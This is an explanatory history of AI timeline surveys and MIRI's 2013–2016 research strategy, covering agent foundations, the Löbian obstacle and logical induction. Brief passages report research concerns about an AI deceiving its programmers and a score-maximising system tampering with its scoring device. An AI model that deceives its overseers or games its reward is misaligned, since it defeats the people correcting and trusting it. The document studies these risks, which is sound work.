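In 2007 Bruce Klein asked people online when AI would surpass human-level intelligence. He was then at both the Singularity Institute and Novamente, Goertzel's company, according to Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. AI Impacts' *Klein AGI Survey* reports that he got 888 answers from unspecified "friends", and that about half gave dates before 2050. His poll was informal, but its respondents expected such AI sooner than LessWrong's readers did two years later.

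Three surveys polled people closer to the field than the LessWrong surveys did. At AGI-09, a conference on general AI, 21 participants said when they thought a machine would pass a Turing test by passing for a person in conversation. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, their dates moved by only a few years when they imagined $100 billion in extra funding, so many of them seem to have agreed with Yudkowsky that money was not the main obstacle. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom 2011) reports 35 answers, collected at an FHI conference in January 2011, about when human-level machine intelligence would exist if no catastrophe stopped progress. Müller and Bostrom then polled four groups in 2012 and 2013, including the participants in two AI conferences, about a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person (AI Impacts, *Müller and Bostrom AI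 Progress Poll*).

| Years | Experts surveyed | Experts' date for a 10% chance | Experts' date for a 50% chance | LessWrong's median for the Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | AGI-09 participants | 2020 | 2040 | 2067 |
| 2011 | FHI conference participants | 2028 | 2050 | 2080 |
| 2012–13 | Four groups combined | 2022 | 2040 | 2089 |

LessWrong's readers gave dates 27 to 49 years later than the experts. Part of the gap arises because the readers were asked about a Singularity, while the experts were asked about a lower bar, a machine that can do most jobs or pass for a person in conversation. The experts were also not typical of AI researchers. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* warns that several of these groups probably included too many people who were especially optimistic about human-level AI, and only 31% of the people Müller and Bostrom approached replied.

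In all three expert surveys, the typical participant gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving within about ten to seventeen years. LessWrong asked its readers only for a median date, so a reader who answered 2089 may still have thought there was a real chance of AGI by 2025. LessWrong's surveys show that most readers did not think an early date was likely, but not how many thought one was possible enough to plan for.

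A 2016 survey reached machine-learning researchers more generally. On the question most similar to those in earlier surveys, their median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2057, according to AI Impacts' *some survey results*. The medians in the older surveys had mostly fallen between 2035 and 2050. AI Impacts had used a stricter definition of human-level AI, which may account for some of the difference, but the result suggests that the conference attendees surveyed earlier had been more optimistic than the field. Even so, the 2016 date is 32 years earlier than the median date LessWrong respondents gave in 2013.

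Researchers' answers in the same survey depended heavily on the question. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people within 122 years. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, so this date ought to be close to the one for all tasks. In the 2023 version, 2,778 respondents gave similarly inconsistent dates, 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations. The date for all tasks was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before.

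## 2013 and 2014: MIRI decides to do mathematics first

MIRI chose its research programme in early 2013 without settling on a date for AGI. Between January and March its staff spent dozens of hours on planning and consulted more than twenty outside advisers. The staff decided to put less effort into public outreach and to focus on the mathematics of Friendly AI. MIRI had already handed its rationality training to a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, and its annual conference to Singularity University.

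On 11 April, about fifty people came to a party in San Francisco for MIRI's relaunch as a mathematics institute. In that month's newsletter, Muehlhauser told supporters that this had been the goal "for roughly a decade". Yudkowsky had come to believe in late 2002 that theory should precede engineering. The new decision was about how a small charity should use its staff and money.

### The reasons MIRI published

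Until then, MIRI's research had included explaining existing ideas about AI risk, studying how AI was likely to develop and what anyone could usefully do about it (which it called strategic research), and working on Friendly AI itself. Within Friendly AI, it separated philosophy problems (such as how to extrapolate human values), which nobody yet knew how to state precisely, from mathematics problems (such as the Löbian obstacle), which it could hand to a mathematician.

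MIRI gave three main reasons for putting mathematics ahead of strategy. Good strategic research was hard to buy because few people knew enough to do it, and newcomers could not catch up while most of the existing analysis was unwritten. MIRI also had a comparative advantage in Friendly AI, since Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to develop its technical side. And mathematics won academic attention faster, because a mathematician can enjoy a clearly stated problem without sharing MIRI's worries about AI. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, commented on a draft of an early result within hours of MIRI posting it. Good philosophy was also hard to buy and slow to interest academics, so MIRI put mathematics ahead of philosophy too.

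Strategic research had another disadvantage, in MIRI's view, because it depended on assumptions that MIRI held but outside researchers might reject. One of these was "AI timelines agnosticism", presumably the view that nobody can say with much confidence when AGI will come. MIRI was therefore not telling mathematicians to hurry because AGI was near. Nor does this show that MIRI expected a long wait, since agnosticism allows for early dates as well as late ones. But none of the three reasons involves how long the mathematics would take, or how long MIRI had to do it.

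In MIRI's review of its 2013 research, Muehlhauser warned that it might take ten doctoral theses' worth of work to get a "2:1 Bayesian update" about an important strategic variable, such as AI timelines. An update of that size doubles the odds, so a person who gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2040 would move to 67%. MIRI planned to run mathematics workshops for about $5,000 each, and it could not have paid for much forecasting that required so much work.

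MIRI also began slowly. It planned small workshops, mostly of four to eight people, and said it might or might not hire new mathematicians, because it first wanted to learn cheaply how to produce this kind of research. It was rather short of money for hiring, so its caution is only weak evidence that it thought it had plenty of time.

### Muehlhauser's longer list

Muehlhauser gave a fuller account in an online discussion later that year. He said he had helped to move MIRI towards technical research for these reasons, among others:

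- Once AGI is clearly close, humanity will be better off with more Friendly AI research already done, except where publishing it helps others to build an unsafe AI.
- Technical problems attract exceptionally able young people, some of whom later turn to strategy. His example was Paul Christiano, a medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, who became interested through the puzzle of using cryptography to confine an AI. He then spent more than 200 hours talking to Carl Shulman, a MIRI researcher, and became a good strategist himself.
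- Some strategic questions may have no answer until somebody tries to build a Friendly AI, such as how much harder it is than an ordinary AGI and how many people can usefully share the work.
- Founders of start-ups have to stop planning at some point and build something, and people who know a science from the inside usually think better about its dangers.
- If AGI came "surprisingly soon, say in 20 years", MIRI and its allies might be the only chance of building a Friendly AI.

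Only the last item depends on AGI arriving early. Muehlhauser treated it as a contingency and called an early date surprising, so he evidently thought a later one more likely. Open Philanthropy's transcript of the October 2013 meeting with MIRI's critics supports this reading. In the meeting, he said he had changed his mind partly because nobody else was going to make technical progress, but largely because of the benefits for strategy, recruitment and academic contacts.

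The critics questioned whether mathematics was the right choice. Steinhardt was not sure that mathematicians had the best skills for the problem, and thought MIRI relied too heavily on formal proof where statistical testing might be enough. Yudkowsky answered that he trusted a statistical guarantee only in situations like those sampled. If a thousand balls drawn from a barrel are all fine, the next ball from the same barrel is very likely to be fine too. But an AI that becomes far more intelligent is in a situation the tests did not sample, which is like drawing from a different barrel.

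Muehlhauser took a middle position and compared the task to sending a robot to Mars. Engineers prove some properties of such a machine, test other parts statistically and duplicate hardware in case a component fails. He said that proofs would be one part of a larger engineering project, and that MIRI was starting with the part nobody else was working on.

Wei Dai disputed the claim that strategic research was hard to buy. He found it easy to write blog posts about his own strategic ideas, and readers valued them. He also worried that MIRI would interest clever people in problems close to AGI, and would have no way to stop them if the work turned out to be dangerous. Muehlhauser replied that a few insiders had already discussed most of the ideas in such posts for years without writing them down. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed FHI, had spent years on his book *Superintelligence*,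 and Muehlhauser was not sure it contained any strategic idea that was new to those insiders.

Dai has the stronger argument here, since people outside the conversation can't use an idea that nobody has written down. MIRI had decided in early 2013 not to invest much in explaining existing ideas, but Muehlhauser concluded in his review of that year that such explanation tended to be more valuable per hour than new strategic research. Dai's objection is a reason to fund more writing on strategy, but it doesn't show that the mathematics was a mistake.

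By the following summer Muehlhauser was more confident in the choice. In MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), he reported that AI researchers had begun to take the risk seriously and were asking what technical work their students could do about it. MIRI wanted an answer ready, and it set a "stretch" goal of raising $1.7 million that year, partly to hire more researchers. The plan doesn't give a date for AGI either.

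In 2013 MIRI expected any mathematician with the right background to understand a clearly stated problem very quickly. A year later it found that newcomers to its workshops struggled to contribute, and it planned to invite mostly people who had followed the research for a long time. Mathematicians may understand a problem in an afternoon but still need months to learn what others have tried and why it failed. If so, extra recruits would not speed up the work much in their first year.

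### From philosophy to mathematics to engineering

In the 2013 MIRI post *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*, Muehlhauser explained how he expected the research to progress. His main historical example was causation. For centuries philosophers asked how anyone could learn what causes what, and some thought it impossible without experiments. Others made ideas such as probability and correlation more precise. In the 1990s the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others turned these ideas into mathematics and showed that observations alone can sometimes reveal causes. Engineers then wrote software that finds causal relations in a dataset within seconds.

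For example, suppose a gardener records each morning whether it rained, whether the sprinkler ran and whether the grass is wet. The gardener finds no correlation between rain and the sprinkler, but each tends to occur with wet grass. If wet grass caused either of the others, rain and the sprinkler would tend to occur together. They don't, so each must be a cause of the wetness, provided that no hidden factor causes any of the correlations. Philosophers had to work out what it means for one thing to cause another, and mathematicians then had to find which patterns in the data each arrangement of causes allows, before a programmer could write the search.

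Muehlhauser placed each part of Friendly AI somewhere along the same path. He thought people were fairly good at turning mathematics into machines, but much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics without leaving anything out. His example of a failure was Solomonoff induction, a mathematical recipe for prediction that weighs every computable explanation of the evidence and favours the shorter ones. Some sophisticated thinkers had claimed that it solved the whole problem of learning from experience, but he disagreed. The later *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* describes one gap. The recipe assumes a reasoner outside the world it is learning about, whereas a real AI would be part of that world.

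Muehlhauser thought a mistake of this kind could be fatal when people built the first self-improving AGI. He called the work "philosophy with a deadline", a phrase he borrowed from Bostrom.

The history of causation suggests that the philosophical stage can take far longer than the others, which is a reason to begin it early. But Muehlhauser had chosen a case in which theory came first. Engineers built steam engines for more than a century before Sadi Carnot published a theory of their efficiency in 1824, and he had those engines to theorise about. They could work in that order because a faulty steam engine endangered only the people near it. Whether theory should come first in AI, as it did in Pearl's work, therefore depends on MIRI's older safety argument that there might be no second attempt, and Muehlhauser's example adds little to that argument.

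The sequence also fits poorly with MIRI's decision to put mathematics first. If philosophy is the slow and error-prone stage, a small group with many years ahead of it might be expected to work on philosophy. One reader of Yudkowsky's posts pointed out that humanity has plenty of technical talent that a project could recruit later, but much less untapped philosophical talent. MIRI could answer that it needed the mathematics to attract the first recruits. It also hoped that the philosophy problems would eventually become mathematics problems, though it had no schedule for this.

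### Why serial work needs time more than people

On 12 June 2013, in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Yudkowsky (2013) argued that a deadline for Friendly AI (FAI) would be harder to meet because extra people could not speed up the work. He expected FAI to need more serial work than an ordinary AGI, meaning research whose steps must follow one another. He thought FAI was more mathematical and more dependent on insight, while the makers of an unsafe AGI could more easily cobble together pieces that different people had built.

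An example with invented figures shows why this matters. A project that needs *s* years of serial work, done one step after another, plus *p* person-years of work that its *n* members can share equally, takes *s* + *p*/*n* years. In this example, Friendly AI needs 15 serial years and 50 shared person-years, and an ordinary AGI needs 5 serial years and 200 shared person-years.

| People on each project | Time to a Friendly AI | Time to an ordinary AGI |
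|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 years | 25 years |
| 20 | 17.5 years | 15 years |

With ten people each, the careful project wins by five years. With twenty each, it loses by two and a half.

A richer world would pay for more AI researchers of both kinds, so Yudkowsky concluded that faster economic growth was probably bad news. He also thought that an unsafe AGI would benefit more from extra computing power than a safe one would. He wished the default arrival date for unsafe AGI were 2055 instead of 2035. He asked whether a well-meaning person should avoid chances to speed up the economy, but he did not propose trying to slow it, which he thought would have very little effect and might be risky.

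The year 2035 was 22 years away, close to the 20 years that Muehlhauser called surprisingly soon. Yudkowsky may have taken that date seriously, but he gave no probability for it and used the two years only to illustrate having more time.

Christiano objected that the argument depended on too many claims. In the comments on *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, he listed five:

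- what matters most for the future is whether the first such AI is Friendly;
- this will happen quite soon;
- it depends mainly on having a theory of how an AI can keep its goals stable;
- the main difficulty of that theory is its serial depth;
- economic growth today noticeably changes how many people share the relevant AI work.

He would not give any of these more than a 50% chance, and he gave all five together less than 1%. He expected the effect to be tiny even if the story was right, and much smaller than the benefit of growth making war less likely.

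Yudkowsky replied that anyone can make an event look improbable by dividing it into enough steps, even one that has already happened. He merged the two claims about theory into one and gave it odds of between 2:1 and 4:1. He gave the first claim odds of between 5:1 and 10:1, and the one about growth at least 10:1. If the last figure is taken as 10:1, the combined probability that the argument is right is between 50% and 66%. Christiano's doubts about the size of the effect would remain even at 66%.

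Yudkowsky dropped the claim that AGI would come "quite soon" from his version because he did not see why it mattered. He answered that even eighty years would not make him relax and conclude that there was enough time for the serial work. This is strong evidence about the link between timelines and theory, because it dates from the time and addresses almost exactly that question. Yudkowsky wanted as much time as possible, but his reason for starting on theory would still have applied if the median estimate had moved from twenty years to eighty.

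Katja Grace, who did research for MIRI and later worked on AI forecasting, thought Yudkowsky had the effect of economic growth backwards. In *Economic growth and parallelization of work* (2013), she argued that growth without a larger population means each person gets more done in a lifetime. One researcher can then do in sequence what several would otherwise have done in parallel, each starting from scratch. A driverless car, for instance, lets a mathematician work during hours otherwise spent driving. On this view, growth makes research more serial, which helps the kind of work Yudkowsky wanted to protect.

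Grace's argument works to the extent that growth speeds up thought. If better tools double the output of a chip factory but give a mathematician only one more hour a day, progress toward the deadline speeds up more than progress on the theory. Grace accepted that growth might speed up some things without speeding up people's ability to think and prepare, but she considered this a separate argument that somebody would have to make.

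Other readers questioned whether Friendly AI was the more serial of the two. One noted that peer review and similar institutions already let many people share naturally serial work, as they had in new areas of mathematics. Another thought serial steps limited progress in computer chips more than in Friendly AI, because the chip industry already had all the money it could use. Friendly AI research had so few people that it might have gained from more of them even if its problems were deeply serial.

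Other disasters could also happen during a longer wait. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other risks combined, and tends to increase it if not. A superintelligent AI could remove most other risks, including those from synthetic biology and nanotechnology, so postponing it leaves people exposed to them for longer. Yudkowsky's plan of 2000 relied on the same reasoning.

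### Whether to start before the problem is clear

Serial work has to begin early, but people who begin early may work on the wrong thing. Ord weighed these considerations in a 2014 essay on when to work on reducing existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its whole future. He used the term "nearsightedness" for the difficulty of seeing what form a distant danger will take. Someone who spends a decade on one approach to AI safety may find that another part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done immediately was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

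He therefore favoured spending the next decade mainly on things that would make later work more effective, such as choosing priorities, acquiring skills and building a movement. He reasoned that an hour spent recruiting early might produce a hundred hours of work later. His argument relied on a fairly long timeline. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the experts' median date for human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers, which left 25 to 35 years before most of the AI risk.

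Ord did count serial depth as a reason to begin early, since some steps must be done in order no matter how many people are working. Builders, for example, cannot put up the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth. But he was less certain of this reason than of any other. The examples he knew from business covered a couple of years at most, which would justify starting a few years before AGI but not several decades.

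His examples may be a poor guide to basic research, as the centuries spent on causation suggest. But Yudkowsky had not estimated how long his own problem would take either. He believed that Friendly AI needed a long sequence of insights, but nobody could list them. The serial argument therefore shows that an early start is better than a late one, but not whether thirty years is enough.

MIRI's own reasons for starting with mathematics are mostly compatible with Ord's argument. He accepted that some early research might be needed to give the subject academic credibility, attract funders and show which problems deserved attention, and Muehlhauser had chosen mathematics largely for such benefits. A reader of the copy that the Global Priorities Project shared online argued that doing interesting research attracts people who want to do research, while only talking about it attracts people who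 like to talk.

Ord later added an argument he had learned from his colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt. If AGI comes early, few people will have worked on making it safe, so each of them will have mattered more. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, based the argument on uncertainty about the date, diminishing returns to extra work and an expected increase in the number of people working on the problem.

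Suppose, to take invented numbers, that ten person-years of work will exist if AGI comes early and 1,000 if it comes late, and that the value of the work grows with the logarithm of the total. One more person-year then adds about a hundred times as much value in the early case as in the late one. Even if the early case has a probability of only 10%, an extra person-year spent preparing for it is worth about eleven times as much as one spent preparing for the late case. In his summary of the report, Cotton-Barratt wrote that people may be doing too little for the case where AI comes soon, although it is relatively unlikely, because nobody will be able to make up the shortfall later. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* later addressed the same question for money, and argued that funders should probably be spending more now.

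One reader of Ord's essay replied that the advantage might cancel out, because whoever solves the easy problems early leaves only hard ones for others. This is a fair point if AGI comes late, but Cotton-Barratt's argument still holds if AGI comes before those others start work.

But his argument supports work that would be ready in time for an early AGI. A theory that takes twenty years is little use if AGI comes in ten, unless the part finished by then is useful by itself. So the possibility of early AGI, which is a reason to start at once, may also be a reason to start on something quicker than a theory.

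### How a short timeline changes the odds

We can use an invented case to calculate how much choosing theory first lowers a group's chance of success. Let *T* be the median number of years until somebody builds an unsafe AGI, and let the chance that nobody has done so by year *t* be 2^(−*t*/*T*). One group takes twenty years to develop a theory and then do the engineering. Another goes straight to engineering a safe system and finishes in five years. Each fails if somebody builds the unsafe AGI first.

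The theory group has a 2^(−20/*T*) chance of finishing in time, and the engineering group has a 2^(−5/*T*) chance. The second chance is 2^(15/*T*) times the first, so the two plans are equally good if the theory group's finished system is 2^(15/*T*) times as likely to work as the engineering group's.

| Median wait, *T* | Theory finished in time | Engineering alone finished in time | How many times as likely to work theory must be |
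|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 71% | 92% | 1.3 |
| 20 years | 50% | 84% | 1.7 |
| 10 years | 25% | 71% | 2.8 |
| 5 years | 6% | 50% | 8 |

A short timeline therefore weakens the case for theory. The theory group needs only a modest improvement in safety to justify fifteen extra years of work if the median is forty years, but an eightfold improvement if the median is five. Starting five years later also cuts the group's chance of finishing in time by about 8% with a forty-year median, and by half with a five-year median. The engineering group's chance falls by the same proportions, so this is a reason for both groups to hurry but does not favour theory.

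Under the formula, AGI has the same chance of arriving each year until it comes, and a different spread of beliefs changes the answer a good deal. Ann and Bob, the imaginary forecasters with narrow and broad timelines, could both have a median of five years. Bob still thinks there is an 18% chance of no AGI within twenty years, so for him theory has to be only 2.8 times as likely to work as engineering to be worth choosing. Ann puts that chance at about 0.3%, so for her theory has to be about 180 times as likely to work. A person with a short but broad timeline can therefore reasonably work on theory in case AGI comes late.

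Extra staff would help if the theory were less serial than Yudkowsky thought. If they could cut the twenty years to twelve, the required advantage with a five-year median would fall from 8 to 2.6. His serial argument is therefore a good reason to begin theory early when there is plenty of time, but it also means that a group that is already late cannot catch up by hiring. Delaying AGI would help more. If nobody could build AGI for the first ten years, and the five-year median applied only after that, the required advantage would be 4 instead of 8.

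The result depends most on how likely engineering is to work without a theory. If a finished theory gives a 50% chance of a safe AI and engineering alone gives 20%, theory is 2.5 times as likely to work, which makes it the better choice for medians of twenty and forty years but not for five or ten. If engineering alone gives 1%, theory is fifty times as likely to work and is the better choice in every row of the table. Yudkowsky thought engineering had almost no chance of working without a theory, so he could prefer theory even with a median of five years.

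## 2014 to 2017: what the mathematical programme produced and how it was judged

In 2014, the year after it chose to concentrate on mathematics, MIRI published a research agenda listing what its theory had to contain. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals its makers give it, how to specify good goals formally, and how to make sure the agent helps its programmers correct their mistakes. Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein had both joined MIRI's research staff that year. They first called the agenda *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, but the later title gave this kind of research its name, agent foundations.

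Most of the agenda concerned reliability, which they divided into four topics:

- realistic world-models: how an agent can learn about a world that contains the agent itself;
- decision theory: what makes one available action better than another;
- logical uncertainty: how to reason well about mathematical claims that nobody has had time to prove or disprove;
- Vingean reflection, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge: how to trust a reasoner more intelligent than oneself.

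They chose problems on which mathematicians could make progress immediately and which ordinary AI research seemed unlikely to solve. They left out program verification because many computer scientists already worked on it. They also left out work that people could safely hand over to an early AI, such as improving computer vision, which an AI could do even if its own vision started out poor. They included the problem of designing an AI with no reason to deceive its programmers, because an AI that had such reasons could not safely be given that task.

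The case for this research did not depend on when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. Soares and Fallenstein asked why anyone should start now if it was "likely to be decades away". They answered that an aligned system needs theoretical groundwork that a misaligned one does not, and they expected the results to help whether such systems arrived in ten years or a hundred. Yudkowsky had taken much the same position in 2013, when he said he would not relax even if they were eighty years away.

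### Solving the problem with unlimited computing power

In *MIRI's Approach* (2015), Soares explained that MIRI's researchers looked for problems by asking what they would still be unable to do if the task were much easier, for instance if they had unlimited computing power and a very simple goal.

He took chess as his model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe correctly argued that a famous chess-playing machine must have a person hidden inside it. But Poe also believed that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the last and a move in chess does not. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon explained how a computer could play perfectly.

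The method starts from the positions in which the game is over and works backwards. A position is a win for the player to move if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and a loss if every move leaves the opponent in a won position. Repeating this step eventually settles the opening position. No real computer could finish, so practical programs approximate the method by looking a limited number of moves ahead and estimating who is winning. But a programmer who did not know the full method would have nothing to approximate.

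Soares thought that AGI was still at Poe's stage. He imagined a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to factories and laboratories, with the single goal of making as much diamond as possible. Nobody knew how to write its program, which would have to model the world, predict the result of each plan and choose the one that led to the most diamond.

Researchers did know how to maximise a score by brute force. The computer uses Solomonoff induction to guess which programs might produce the score, then picks the actions that these programs predict will score highest. But the programs predict only numbers and contain nothing labelled "carbon atom", so the computer cannot use them to count diamonds. A diamond-maker would also have to keep the same goal after discovering that atoms consist of smaller particles. Its makers cannot simply replace the goal with a score, because the surest way to get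 a high score may be to tamper with the scoring device and fix it at the maximum.

One LessWrong reader objected that unlimited computing power might make the problem harder. The objection has some merit, because only a very powerful search would find a way to break into the scoring device, so part of the danger comes from an assumption meant to simplify the problem. But Soares had an example of a much weaker search that found an unwelcome solution. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a simple evolutionary program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One resulting circuit worked as a radio and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. They would not have noticed this if they had tested the design on a simulated circuit board that left out radio waves.

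The chess example is less reassuring about how long the work would take. *MIRI's Approach* counts 46 years from Shannon's paper to Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion. At that pace, a complete theory of AGI in 2015 would have led to a first-rate practical system in 2061. Programmers had working chess programs within about ten years, but Shannon had helped them by describing an approximation in the same paper as the perfect method. MIRI's researchers had no such approximation for most of their problems and could not say how long finding one would take.

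### The Löbian obstacle step by step

The Löbian obstacle, MIRI's best-known problem in Vingean reflection, concerns an agent that acts only on proof. Write *T* for the agent's system of logic, and □*P* for the claim, stated within *T*, that *T* has a proof of *P*. Löb's theorem then reads:

If *T* proves □*P* → *P*, then *T* proves *P*.

The proof uses a sentence *L* that is equivalent to "if *T* proves *L*, then *P*" (in symbols, □*L* → *P*). Logicians can build such sentences with the method Kurt Gödel used for his incompleteness theorems.

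1. Suppose *T* proves *L*. It then also proves □*L* → *P*, because the two are equivalent.
2. *T* can check its own proofs, so it proves □*L* as well. Together these give a proof of *P*. *T* can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves □*L* → □*P*.
3. Now assume that *T* proves □*P* → *P*. Combined with step 2, this means that *T* proves □*L* → *P*.
4. That statement is equivalent to *L*, so *T* proves *L*, and therefore □*L*.
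5. From □*L* and □*L* → *P*, *T* proves *P*.

If *P* is "0 = 1", the theorem implies that a system which proves that it cannot prove "0 = 1" will also prove "0 = 1".

This is why such an agent cannot give blanket approval to a successor that uses the same logic. It would need to prove □(*b* is safe) → (*b* is safe) for every action *b* that the successor might take, but *T* proves this only for actions that *T* can already prove safe directly. The agent would have to check each action in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a more capable successor. The same difficulty arises when an AI rewrites itself.

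Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out the problem in a 2013 paper on "tiling agents", which build successors of the same design that do the same in turn, like a repeating pattern of floor tiles. The simplest way round the problem is to give each successor a weaker logic. Let *T*₀ be ordinary arithmetic, *T*₁ be *T*₀ plus the assumption that everything *T*₀ proves is true, and so on upwards. An agent that uses *T*₁₀ can trust a successor that uses *T*₉, but after ten generations the last agent cannot trust any successor. The paper's "infinite waterfall" was an attempt to make the sequence of weaker logics endless.

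Another attempt was Fallenstein's "parametric polymorphism", one of the three lines of work that progressed most at MIRI's April 2013 workshop. It replaces the ten with an unspecified number κ. The agent proves that a plan is safe whatever κ is, and trusts a successor whose κ is one lower. Each generation still uses up one unit, but no agent has to specify how many are left.

Fallenstein and the computer scientist Ramana Kumar then studied self-reference in HOL, a logic used in proof-checking software. According to MIRI's announcement of their result, *New paper* (2015), Kumar had already shown that HOL contains a model of itself if it contains a model of set theory. He and Fallenstein showed that a simpler axiom is enough to supply the model of set theory. They planned to work on toy agents inside the software next.

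Löb's theorem can also be useful. Patrick LaVictoire and his co-authors studied programs that play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Suppose that two programs can read each other's code, and that each cooperates exactly when it finds a proof that the other will. Löb's theorem shows that they can both cooperate, even though each program's choice depends on the other's. Let *P* be "both cooperate". If there is a proof of *P*, each program can find a proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate and *P* is true. This argument can be carried out in the logic the programs use, so that logic proves □*P* → *P*. By Löb's theorem it also proves *P*, and both programs cooperate if they search long enough to find the proof.

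A critic on LessWrong doubted that the obstacle mattered. Programmers routinely prove facts about software even though no general method can do so for every program, the critic argued, and an AI could demand a proof of safety for each proposed change to itself. A defender of MIRI replied that MIRI's work started from this idea, and that the trouble comes when a change affects the part of the AI that decides which proofs to accept. The defenders' side also argued that even a copy of a human brain could not safely make a billion changes to itself by ordinary reasoning, because it would either go wrong or stop once it saw how much confidence each change required.

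The defenders were right that checking individual changes does not solve the problem. But the obstacle as stated applies to an idealised agent that chooses its actions by proving them safe, and today's AI systems do not work that way. Any lesson for real systems has to come from the broader question of how one reasoner can trust another whose choices it cannot predict.

### Logical induction

An agent could avoid the obstacle by settling for high probability instead of proof, but ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematics. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows logically from every statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. A statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfectly consistent reasoner would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without doing any calculation.

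*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) described a reasoner that can have such doubts and reduce them by thinking. The paper treated the reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so a reasoner that gives the claim a 30% probability will buy or sell a share for 30 cents. The prices change daily as a slow theorem-prover adds to a list of proven statements.

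The reasoner trades with computer programs, called traders, that try to profit. On each day *n*, a trader reads the prices and decides how much of each claim to buy or sell. A trader is efficient if the time it takes to work out its strategy grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. Its wealth depends on which unproven claims are true, so Garrabrant and colleagues valued its holdings in every "world", or assignment of true and false, that is consistent with the statements proven so far. A trader exploits the market if, over time, these possible values have a lower limit but no upper limit. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit its prices.

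The lower limit means that reckless gambling does not count as exploiting the market. A trader that buys a share in an unproven conjecture every day for 50 cents could become very rich, but its possible losses also grow without limit while the conjecture remains open.

The long-run guarantees all come from imagining a fault in the prices and asking how somebody could profit from it.

| Lasting fault in the prices | How a trader would profit | What the criterion guarantees |
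|---|---|---|
| The price of a claim keeps swinging between 30 and 70 cents | Buy at 30, sell at 70 and repeat | Every price eventually settles |
| "A" and "not A" together cost $1.20 | Sell both, since only one will pay out $1 | The final prices obey the laws of probability |
| "The *n*th digit of π is a 7" costs 20 cents for every large *n* | Sell the shares and pay out on about one in ten | The price approaches 10 cents, if late digits are hard to predict |
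| Provable claims of an easily recognised kind stay cheap until their proofs appear | Buy each claim early | The prices of such claims approach $1, often long before the proofs appear |

In the first case the trader makes 40 cents per cycle and never has more than 30 cents at risk, so its profit grows without limit. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) uses this argument to sketch the proof that prices settle. A logical inductor also learns what its own current probabilities are, and learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. Löb's theorem rules out something close to this trust for an agent that relies on proof.

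The algorithm can find prices that satisfy the criterion because a rule requires each trader's orders to change smoothly as prices change. If a trader buys a single claim when its price is low and sells when it is high, there must be a price in between at which it does neither, and the market can choose that price. If the trader buys at every price, the market can charge $1, at which no buyer can profit. A more general theorem covers many claims at once. The algorithm combines the traders into one "supertrader", adding more of them each day, and sets prices at which the supertrader cannot gain.

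Garrabrant and colleagues called the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", because it wastes computing power, has no method for choosing which questions to work on, and comes with only weak limits on how long good behaviour takes to appear. The criterion also allows any finite number of bad days, so replacing the first million days of prices with random numbers would still leave a logical inductor. The criterion by itself therefore guarantees nothing about how good the prices will be by any particular date, which is a serious weakness for a theory that has to be useful before somebody else builds an AGI.

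As pure research, the programme went faster than MIRI had expected. In a public Q&A in October 2016, Soares recalled that a year earlier he had named five big open problems and said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years (MIRI 2016). He said that Scott Garrabrant, who had the idea for logical induction, "promptly" made serious progress on two or perhaps three. Soares's colleague Rob Bensinger reported that Scott Aaronson, a prominent theoretical computer scientist, considered the logical induction paper important. Bensinger also acknowledged that no leading decision theorist had publicly endorsed MIRI's work on decision theory.

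### Open Philanthropy's review

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation then headed by Holden Karnofsky, tried to find out how good MIRI's research was. It asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results from the previous eighteen months, preferably work by newer staff. Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. It also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student.

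| Work | Subject | Reviewers | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reference in HOL | Reflective reasoning | Two advisers, one outside academic | Technically impressive |
| Optimal predictors (draft) | Logical uncertainty | Two advisers, two outside academics | Very mixed |
| Inductive coherence | Logical uncertainty | Two advisers, two outside academics | Nontrivial but unimpressive |
| Learning when feedback is delayed | Logical uncertainty | Two advisers, two outside academics | Nontrivial but unimpressive |
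| Logical induction (not yet written up) | Logical uncertainty | Christiano and Daniel Dewey | No separate rating reported |

Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, also spent about a hundred hours trying to understand the agenda. After a day-long meeting, the group concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress. It compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

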